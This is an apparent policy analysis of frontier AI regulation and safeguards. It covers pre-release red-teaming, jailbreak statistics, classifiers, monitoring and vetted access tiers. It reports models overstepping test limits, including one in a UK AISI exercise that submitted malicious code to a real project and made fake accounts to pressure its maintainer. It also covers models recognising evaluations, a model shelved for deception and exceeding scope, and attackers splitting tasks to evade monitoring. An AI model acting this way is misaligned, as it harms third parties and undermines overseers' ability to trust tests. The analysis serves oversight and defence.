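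Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, says the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. R Street's Adam Thierer expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Theresa Payton, the White House's chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody really understands what will put their model "in the penalty box".

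A developer that doesn't know the standard can't prepare to meet it or show that officials held a rival to a lower one. Customers face the same problem. In June, a bank on OpenAI's list had nearly two weeks of access to Sol that its competitors did not, and a bank left off the list had no criteria to read and nobody to appeal to.

Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organizations from left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. They argue that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs. Those labs can leave 30 days in their schedules, set up the secure environment and access logs in advance, and pick the right version to submit, while a newcomer may first learn of these requirements when an official calls. But many companies with less advanced models will probably avoid the review and its month-long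 delay, so the disadvantage falls mainly on companies that are about to catch up.

The framework covers only closed models, and developers of open-weight models have mixed feelings about their exclusion. It spares them a review, but some told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and they don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The exclusion is also odd from a safety standpoint. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so only a review before release can prevent harm from an open-weight model.

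Including open-weight models in the framework would cover some American developers but not the Chinese developers Washington worries about most. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Its developer, Moonshot, has no reason to seek the US government's favor. An American open-weight developer might then spend 30 days in review while a Chinese competitor released a similar model. Excluding open-weight models avoids that unfairness but leaves both countries' open-weight models unreviewed.

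### China's filing requirement

China requires clearance by law and publishes much of the standard. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023, applies to services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilize people. Their providers must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator. This is formally only a filing, but companies treat it as an approval because officials test the service and can send it back. A 2024 technical standard sets pass marks. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The regulator also publishes lists of the services that have filed.

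Chinese officials are largely checking for forbidden political content, and publishing the pass mark for that reveals much less than publishing one for hacking ability would. The measures also apply to services for the public in mainland China rather than to models themselves, so they don't stop a developer from posting weights for foreigners to download. They are a poor template for controlling cyber capabilities, and few Americans would want the censorship. But a Chinese start-up can look up whether it has to file, what the assessment covers and which rivals have passed, while an American start-up that missed the 4 August meeting can't look up any of this for the US framework.

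## Compulsory testing before release

Chinese law requires a chatbot to pass a test before the public can use it. No federal law in the United States requires developers to test frontier models, although OpenAI and Anthropic test theirs extensively and let government staff try them before release. A law requiring tests might therefore add few at those two companies. It would mainly change who chooses the tests and what happens to a model that fails.

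### How pre-release red-teaming works

Red-teaming is strictly only the part where testers attack the model, but the result means little without measurements before and after it. For a model that is good at hacking, the whole process goes roughly like this:

1. **Choose the harms.** The developer decides what it most wants to prevent. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the list includes break-ins to industrial control systems, an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar theft from international banks.
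2. **Measure the model without safeguards.** Testers switch off the filters and set hacking tasks, to learn what an attacker who got past everything would have. The developer does this first, and UK AISI and CAISI run tests of their own.
3. **Attack the model with safeguards.** The developer's staff, hired firms, bounty hunters and government testers all try to make the protected model do forbidden tasks. The tasks should be ones that a weaker model can usually complete. Otherwise a failed attack may only mean that the task was too hard.
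4. **Compare with existing tools.** Someone gives the same tasks to older and rival models. This is mostly the developer's job, though CAISI also publishes comparisons.
5. **Fix.** Only the developer can retrain a classifier or the model.
6. **Retest.** The testers who found a jailbreak try it again, along with variations on it.
7. **Decide.** The developer decides whether to release, at least formally.

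Retesting a model after a fix is easy to skip. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says that finding the jailbreak took six hours and that a configuration problem then kept the institute from checking OpenAI's fix.

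The developer also hires the private testers and sets their terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions and expected different terms in future. But unless reviewers are free to disclose vetoes, readers of a favorable review can't tell how many unfavorable ones the developer has blocked.

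### The tests of Fable 5

Without safeguards, the model behind Fable 5 was clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in one test the model wrote a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine in 221 of 250 tries (88%), compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. UK AISI judged it capable of attacking a small, weakly defended company network once it had a foothold. The question before launch was therefore whether the safeguards would work.

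| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Public bounty** | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on a single task |
| **Private bounty** | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| **UK AISI** | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions within hours; later, sometimes, several steps of an attack |
| **Trajectory Labs** | Five days adapting one attack, about five more seeking a universal one | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
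| **10a Labs** | About 20 hours | No success at getting ransomware |
| **Anthropic's automated attacker** | Up to 400 exchanges per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% on Opus 4.8 |

These results are good, but they have limits, most of which Anthropic itself acknowledges. Participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. They couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker could try. When Fable 5 went on sale, UK AISI was still adapting an attack that it thought might succeed on long tasks.

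The classifiers were also slow. When Anthropic ran a set of exploit-writing tasks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. Anthropic doesn't report how much of an exploit the model had built by then.

### The tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI relied more on automated attacks. It spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running a thousand Nvidia A100 chips for about a month. To check whether a successful jailbreak was also useful, OpenAI measured how well the jailbroken model performed on CyberGym, a set of tasks about reproducing known software flaws.

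With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly weakened the model. With safeguards on, the attacker solved 10.0% of the tasks. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the same attack's success rate fell to 0%. The retest covered only that attack, so it doesn't show how many others would work.

Four private firms also tested the model for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the system that decides what to block, which ordinary attackers can't see. UK AISI had the same access and could also read the exact wording of the policy. It found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and some worked for long attacks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but UK AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI still released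 the model to the public on 9 July.

The test results for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 can't be compared fairly. GPT-5.6 did much worse, but UK AISI had inside information about OpenAI's defenses and several rounds in which to use it. It had only a short time with Fable 5 and warned against treating its progress as a measure of relative strength. The test results alone can't explain why the government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5, which had no known universal jailbreak, but a few weeks later raised no public objection to the general release of GPT-5.6, which had had several.

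### Why testing did not prevent the June order

Testers in the public bounty had already found two narrow jailbreaks much like what Amazon's researchers did. Both involved rewording or restructuring a fairly simple request. Anthropic published this on launch day, three days before the order. The testers were looking mainly for universal jailbreaks because, as OpenAI explains, a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and an attacker who needs a new trick for each step will make slow progress.

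The government had access to the model, and anyone could read that narrow jailbreaks existed, but nobody had agreed on which test results were acceptable. Anthropic therefore had no standard to pass, and the testers' conclusions didn't bind the officials who reacted on 11 and 12 June to Amazon's report.

A binding pass mark would have changed this, but how much depends on the mark.

| Possible pass mark | Fable 5 at launch | GPT-5.6 at public launch |
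|---|---|---|
| **No jailbreak of any kind** | Fails, since testers had found narrow ones | Fails |
| **No unrepaired universal jailbreak after a set amount of expert work** | Probably passes, unless UK AISI needed longer | Passes only if the testers stop after the last repair |
| **No more help for attackers than existing models give** | Passes on Anthropic's figures | Hard to say, because OpenAI permits more security work |

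No developer could meet the strictest pass mark, so it would amount to a ban. Under either of the other two, Amazon's report would probably not have overturned a pass, and Lutnick would have had to explain what had changed since the test. The middle mark might also have delayed Fable 5 for a few weeks while UK AISI finished its work. Anthropic would have disliked the delay, but probably less than the shutdown.

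Passing a compulsory test wouldn't by itself have protected Anthropic from export law. Congress would have to legislate that a model that has passed stays on the market unless someone produces new evidence of a kind specified in the law.

Officials would also have to specify the test in detail. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 browser flaws that both Anthropic and CAISI use, Anthropic scored Mythos Preview at 69% and put Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5, while CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57% and put GPT-5.5 ahead of Opus 4.8. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since Anthropic's testers prompted a model that gave up early to keep trying. Until officials settled such details, whether Mythos Preview scored above or below a 60% pass mark could depend on who ran the test.

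### What 300 failed attacks prove

If testers make 300 attempts to find a universal jailbreak and all of them fail, the result limits how high the success rate could plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

Call the chance of success on each attempt *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make such a run of failures only 5% likely:

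(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A shortcut for estimating the upper bound is to divide 3 by the number of attempts. For the 100,000 attempts in Anthropic's public bounty, the result is 3 in 100,000.

Neither number is as reassuring as it sounds, because an attacker can also try more than once. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300. This is the same calculation in reverse, and it holds for a test of any size, so a clean result can't rule out that an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did will probably succeed.

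By the same reasoning, if 1,000 hours of attacks produce no universal jailbreak, testers still can't rule out an average of one every 330 hours or so. That is about eight weeks of full-time work for one person, which is not much for an intelligence service.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and that future attackers resemble the testers. Neither assumption holds for determined attackers. They learn from each failure, as UK AISI did when it extended its jailbreak from single questions to longer tasks. They may have better tools than bounty hunters who can't automate anything. They also share what works, so a jailbreak that took one person a million tries can work for others on the first try once the wording is online.

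The testers' attempts may not be independent either. If 300 attempts consist of 30 ideas, each worded ten ways, the effective number is closer to 30, and the upper bound rises to almost 10%.

The tests are still useful, but a regulator should ask for more than a count of failures, such as how many experts worked for how long, with what access, and how different their methods were. Anthropic used similar terms for Fable 5, expecting its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts but not to hold forever.

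### Models that suspect a test

A test is less informative if the model can recognize that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's model from November, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model does what people intend, including when it has an opportunity to do something else. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave for customers.

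The model could raise the possibility of a test and carry on as usual, so the 96% figure doesn't show how often it behaved differently. Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring that. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states, and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema's complaint that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, seems fair.

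Figures for other models are much lower, though the tests aren't comparable. UK AISI found signs of test awareness in 3.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in one test and 9% in another. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Sol's output mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate could mean that Sol detected tests less often or that its output mentioned them less often when it did.

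A model's awareness that it is being tested mostly weakens good results as evidence, because bad behavior still counts even if the model thought the situation was unreal. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating such behavior as important evidence, partly because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated.

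Testers can also check whether a model is hiding its abilities. Apollo gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, and Sol's accuracy didn't drop. A model's awareness of being tested probably matters less for jailbreaks, which were the issue in June, because much of the protection comes from separate classifiers that screen traffic whether or not the main model detects a test. But if a law required developers to test for deception as well as hacking, the regulator would need tests that resemble ordinary work, and would have to keep replacing them.

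### Tests that reached real systems

Measuring a dangerous model without its safeguards means running a dangerous model without its safeguards. In 2026 this went wrong several times.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' real systems during tests. The same outside partner built all four tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

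UK AISI deliberately gave the models it tested internet access because real attackers have it. It asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model instead took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI (2026) says that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted. The news site Forkast reports 19 such actions in 122 runs across seven models, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

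A law requiring this kind of testing would probably lead to more of it, including at companies with less experience than UK AISI. This is a good reason to regulate the test environment as well as the model. UK AISI now holds that the environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes UK AISI made before resuming most of these tests around 1 October: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of test design.

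The incidents also arguably support testing. Järviniemi and colleagues reran the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar problems in other companies' models. It is better to learn this from a few dozen runs in a government laboratory than from customers, provided the laboratory is sealed.

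### Techniques found after release

Many more people will attack a model after its release than during testing, however long the testing lasts. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, someone claimed to have jailbroken it, though Anthropic said the jailbreak wasn't real (SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Amazon's finding reached the White House two days after launch. A pass therefore shows only how a model and its safeguards performed on a certain date against the techniques the testers knew.

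This is a reason not to treat a pass as permanent, but the law could still require one. Because the developer of a hosted model can repair its safeguards after release, the law could also require testing to continue and specify when a new finding would reopen the decision to allow release. OpenAI already plans to run its automated attacks continuously while GPT-5.6 is in use. Anthropic has promised to give the government any new safeguards it builds in response to a jailbreak, so that officials can test them. Both measures are voluntary, but a statute could require them of every developer.

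### When OpenAI stopped its own release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and one on reporting what it had done.

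No official had ordered this, and no customer lost a model they were using. It is about the best outcome testing before release can produce, and critics of compulsory testing can reasonably say that it happened without a law.

But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard for passing and judged the result. In July it had released GPT-5.6 while reporting that the model went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter, but outsiders can't tell what standard it applied either time. They also can't count on a company with less money or a closer rival to make the same choice.

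The case also raises a problem for the cyber-only threshold in Trump's June order. An official who tested GPT-6.1 Astra only for hacking ability could have passed it without noticing the deception that worried OpenAI.

### Who wants compulsion, and the objections

A law on compulsory testing might oblige developers to report their own test results, to hand the model over for government testing, or to pass tests before releasing it. Roytburg and Nolan report that the Biden administration had required companies to submit safety tests to the government, but that Trump rescinded the requirement on his first day in office as overly burdensome.

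Beyond a duty to report, Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, a position it repeated on the night of the shutdown. When the order ended, it called for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". Anthropic has an interest in such rules because it already does most of the work they would require of its competitors. Several bills in Congress would set up government evaluations of frontier models, and one would require approval before release.

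Cost is probably the weakest objection to compulsory testing for the largest companies. If an hour on an A100 costs $1.50, OpenAI's automated search cost about $1 million, which is very little for a company of its size. Skilled people are scarcer than money. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving them from other teams, which a start-up couldn't easily do. A law could spare most start-ups by covering only models above a certain capability.

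Delay is a more serious problem, because it also keeps a model from the people who would use it for defense. Thorough testing of GPT-5.6 took over a month, longer than the 30 days of access in the federal framework. Some of that time overlapped with the preview for selected customers, so a testing requirement wouldn't necessarily add a month to every release. But it would prevent developers from launching while testers are still working, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

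The government may also have too few testers. UK AISI, one of the most experienced public testing bodies, says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, or roughly one every three and a half weeks. It stopped its riskiest cyber tests for about two months after an incident of its own. If British or American law had required a pass from that institute, every release that depended on those tests would have had to wait. Lawmakers could license private testers to share the work, but they would then have to stop developers from vetoing the testers' reports. Anthropic has offered computing power and staff to work alongside government evaluators, which would add capacity but make the evaluators more dependent on the company they are judging.

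The scheme suits open-weight models least, because users can strip out their safeguards and the regulator would have to judge what the model can do without them. On that basis Fable 5 would have failed almost any cyber test, since without its safeguards it is Mythos 5. A single pass mark for all models would be either far too lenient for open-weight models or impossible for hosted ones to meet. With separate marks, the regulator could stop an American developer from publishing its weights at all, which would handicap it more against Chinese competitors than a 30-day review would.

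## Controls at the point of use

Testing before release leads to a single decision about the whole model, but the provider of a hosted model can also decide whether to fulfil each request after release. For example, it can help one customer with a billing system and refuse to write an exploit for another. The measures that make this possible are called deployment-layer controls. Some restrict requests based on their content, and others based on who is making them.

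| Control | What it acts on | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier** | One request or the answer to it | Blocks the exchange |
| **Fallback** | A blocked request | A weaker model answers instead |
| **Withdrawal of a capability** | A whole subject, such as biology | Nobody gets the strong model's help with it |
| **Identity check** | The account holder | Confirms who the person is |
| **Access tier** | A vetted person or organization | Relaxes the classifiers for them |
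| **Data retention** | Past requests and answers | Lets the provider look back |
| **Monitoring** | Patterns across requests and accounts | Finds attacks that no single request gives away |
| **Account ban** | The account | Ends access |

Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains. A user who asks for a summary of a web page can therefore trigger a block with text she has never seen. In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model, labelled as such, then answers and stays in the conversation until she switches back. Software that uses Fable through the API gets a refusal unless its developer has set up a fallback. A false alarm can halt an automated job overnight, which is more serious than the nuisance it causes in a chat.

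Anthropic also charges for some refusals. Someone testing the biology or distillation classifiers for weaknesses pays for each failed attempt, which Anthropic hopes will disrupt coordinated attacks. Users whose legitimate requests are refused by mistake also pay, so Anthropic charges only in the categories with the fewest false alarms. Cybersecurity isn't one of them, probably because defenders and attackers make so many of the same requests.

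### The safety margin

Requests about computer code range from plainly harmless, such as asking why a login page crashes, to plainly harmful, such as asking for several exploits chained together. Some requests in between are ambiguous. Someone who asks for the security holes in a program, for example, could want them for defense or attack. Anthropic blocks the ambiguous and harmful requests and, as a safety margin, also blocks the probably harmless requests closest to the ambiguous ones.

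The margin keeps a harmful request blocked even if the classifier rates it as somewhat less harmful than it is. It also limits the effect of minor jailbreaks, which get some blocked requests through, but only ones that Anthropic blocked as a precaution.

This works if a disguise makes a request look only slightly more innocent. A disguise that made a request for an exploit look exactly like a request for a routine repair would defeat a margin of any width.

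A wide margin also makes jailbreak counts misleading. When a provider blocks more harmless requests, testers have more rules to break, so they can report more successful jailbreaks even as the danger falls.

### The June repair

The classifier that Anthropic trained in response to Amazon's finding blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also leads to more refusals of harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how often other jailbreaks fail or how often Fable 5 refuses harmful requests overall. When the technique does get through, Anthropic says, the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

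Outsiders know roughly what the new classifier achieved, but Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests it refuses. These refusals seem to have remained a problem. In September, Anthropic was still telling users of Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity work, even though the models can help with routine tasks.

### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

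Even a very accurate classifier mostly flags harmless requests, because harmful ones are rare. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

- Harmful requests stopped: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Harmless requests stopped: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only about one flagged request in 102 is harmful. The provider can reduce false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but the classifier then misses more harmful requests. The rates below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

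| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Extra false alarms for each extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loose** (catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 90 | About 1,000 | – |
| **Middle** (99% and 1%) | 99 | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| **Strict** (99.9% and 5%) | 99.9 | About 50,000 | About 44,000 |

Each additional harmful request caught inconveniences more innocent users than the last, so the right threshold depends on how much harm one missed request could do. Inconveniencing 44,000 users is justified to stop a request that could help someone make a pathogen, but even 1,000 is too many if the request would yield an exploit that Anthropic's smallest model can also write. A provider should therefore set different thresholds for different subjects. The threshold can also be stricter with fallback than with outright refusal, because the 10,000 innocent users still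 get an answer from a fairly good model.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes one way to set thresholds for the classifiers that check requests and those that check answers. The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while holding false alarms under fixed limits, such as an increase of no more than half a percentage point on a set of ordinary conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic seems instead to have started from the protection it wanted and accepted the resulting false alarms.

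### How well classifiers hold

The 2025 system refused about 19 more conversations in a random sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a more accurate two-stage version that needs less compute. Its second stage is a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system adds 3.5% to the compute used and refuses 0.05% of real requests. Testers attacking it found about one high-risk vulnerability for every 198,000 queries, the lowest rate of any system in the paper.

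At launch, Fable 5's classifiers triggered in just under 5% of sessions. If a session contains ten requests on average, that is about 0.5% of requests, ten times the rate in the paper. The difference is at least partly deliberate, since Fable 5 launched with an unusually wide safety margin and its classifiers cover more subjects than the paper's.

Such classifiers are good at stopping people who copy a jailbreak from the internet. Before launch, one of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 single-message harmful cyber requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable complied with none of them. Experts with time have more success getting past the classifiers, as UK AISI showed with both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

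Anthropic's stated goal is to make the remaining jailbreaks take so much time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It doesn't claim to stop those experts for good. Classifiers that only slow attackers down are of little use unless someone is monitoring for attacks.

### Monitoring, retention and bans

An attacker can split a job into requests that each look innocent and spread them over several conversations or accounts. To detect this, the provider has to keep requests and compare them over time. Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for Mythos-class models, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud service. It promised not to train new models on the data, to log each time an employee views it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

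Long attacks are easier to notice than short ones. If monitoring detects one harmful step in ten, an attack with 30 harmful steps goes unnoticed about 4% of the time (0.9^30), assuming each step's chance of detection is independent of the others. But detecting a step late may not help much if the attacker already has a working exploit by then.

Monitoring also lets a provider ban accounts without banning everyone a classifier flags. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a harmless user who sends 50 requests has only about one chance in 7,000 of triggering five or more flags, so a provider could investigate every account with five flags and disturb few harmless users. But some harmless users trigger far more false alarms than others. Someone who tests a bank's defenses for a living may trigger five in a morning, and her record will look much like a criminal's.

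Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists repeated usage policy violations and opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban. A banned user can appeal through a form, and Anthropic's own safeguards staff review the case. A ban hurts an honest customer more than a professional attacker, who can buy another account on the gray market.

Retention also has drawbacks for customers, particularly those that handle confidential data. Anthropic has since allowed some organizations to use the models without retention for internal work. It is also developing a system that would let eligible customers keep the records on cloud infrastructure they control.

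### Withdrawing biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, although it wanted biologists as customers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why. The company's tests showed that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help they couldn't find elsewhere, and the classifier couldn't yet tell that help apart from help with legitimate research. The two can look very similar. To develop the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

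Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Withdrawing one subject let Anthropic sell the rest immediately. The company then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. The new version, released in August, cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People can now ask Fable about their lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

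Anthropic could have treated Amazon's finding the same way, by blocking all requests to repair insecure code until the new classifier was ready. Programmers would have complained, and Fable would have been worse for two weeks. But most customers would have kept it, and the government would have had its stopgap without a license requirement.

### Access for vetted users

A classifier can't tell a bank's security tester from an attacker if both type the same words. Providers therefore vet users and relax the safeguards for those who pass. Anthropic started Project Glasswing this way, choosing a small group of partners and consulting the US government on its plans to add more. It said at launch that it wanted cybersecurity organizations to be able to apply "in a more systematic manner". After the June order, the government approved the returning organizations itself.

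Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current access arrangement, which dates from 9 November. The two are again the same model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that want Mythos 5.2 can now apply through either of two verification programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

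The cyber program began in April with one tier of access to less capable models. Since October it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the criteria in some detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work allowed** | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids |
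| **Applicants** | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| **Evidence** | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Also proof of expertise, such as accreditation or past test reports | Also authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet |
| **User limit** | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| **Reviewer** | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
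| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |

Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. It also requires applicants to take security measures, because anyone who stole a vetted company's login would also get the relaxed safeguards. For example, organizations must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and those in the higher tiers must run background checks. But Anthropic largely relies on organizations' own statements that they have taken these measures.

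Approval covers work on the applicant's own code and systems, as well as independent bug hunting. A security firm that wants to use Mythos for its clients needs separate permission, and the clients are not allowed to prompt the model themselves.

Access has widened quickly. In April only a small group of partners could use a Mythos model. By October a self-employed bug hunter with a paid plan, a passport and a phone camera could apply for one and hope for an answer in two days. Defense Access doesn't cover writing exploits, so she wouldn't get the full model. Even so, the scheme now depends much more on that tier's classifiers and less on knowing the customers personally.

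OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. According to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI restricted a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, two weeks after Anthropic's program began. The newsletter's writer had a request blocked one morning, went through Anthropic's process, and was approved that afternoon.

### When the provider says no

An organization that fails to get into Anthropic's program can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic's instructions don't mention an appeal to anyone else. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

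OpenAI appears to be stricter. In a thread on its community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complains that the program rejected him although he had passed the identity check. OpenAI's support staff replied that they couldn't override or explain the result, and that the program "does not support retries or appeals", though they later agreed to keep looking into his case. In another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user lost access when his paid plan lapsed and couldn't get verified again after he resubscribed. Two complaints can't show how often this happens, and both users suspected a software bug. But the staff described a policy of not allowing appeals, whereas a company refused by BIS can appeal to the bureau's Under Secretary.

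Unlike a company that receives a letter from Commerce, a refused applicant can go to another provider. The researcher in the first thread, for example, already belonged to Anthropic's program. Having another option helps as long as several providers offer models of similar strength and don't all use the same criteria.

Providers can also restrict a model without telling anyone. Tech Jacks Solutions, relaying press reports, says that Fable 5 launched with some safeguards that silently degraded its answers to certain developers' requests. Anthropic admitted within two days that this was the "wrong tradeoff" and made the blocks visible. A developer whose program worked badly on 10 June couldn't have known whether the cause was a fault in the code or an undisclosed restriction. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* makes the related point that customers in general depend on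 safeguards they don't operate.

Private gatekeepers also have commercial interests. The subjects Fable 5 blocks include a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. There may be good safety reasons for this, but the rule also prevents Anthropic's competitors from using its best model for some of their most valuable work. A government agency that made such a rule could expect Congress to ask whether it was protecting a company from competition.

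### Compared with a nationality ban

The June order sorted people by citizenship, which has little to do with what they ask a model to do. If 60% of the same million requests came from foreigners, and harmful requests were equally common among foreigners and citizens, a nationality ban that worked perfectly would stop 60 of the 100 harmful requests and about 600,000 harmless ones. The classifier, at the middle threshold above, would stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Even if foreigners sent every harmful request, the ban would stop only one more than the classifier, and it would still block about 600,000 harmless requests.

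The two approaches also treat individuals very differently.

| Person | Nationality ban | Controls at the point of use |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer in Lyon with a spreadsheet** | Cut off | Gets an answer |
| **American criminal who wants ransomware** | Gets whatever the model will write | Blocked, unless he has a good jailbreak |
| **Canadian bug hunter** | Cut off | Can apply for Defense Access |
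| **Security tester at an Ohio bank** | Unaffected | Often blocked until her employer is approved |
| **Russian officer with a bought American account, asking for an exploit** | Gets through | Usually blocked |
| **The same officer, asking for help with ordinary software** | Gets through | Gets through |

Anthropic's identity check wouldn't have made the June order workable. It accepts a driver's license, which doesn't show citizenship, so Anthropic could have checked every customer and still not known whom the order covered.

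The advantage of a nationality ban, if it worked, is that it would deny a foreign military the whole model, including help with ordinary programming and analysis that there is no reason for a classifier to block. It would also make distillation harder. Fable 5 had a classifier for distillation from the first day, but US agencies say Moonshot took data from the model anyway. If they are right, the classifier missed at least some of the distillation.

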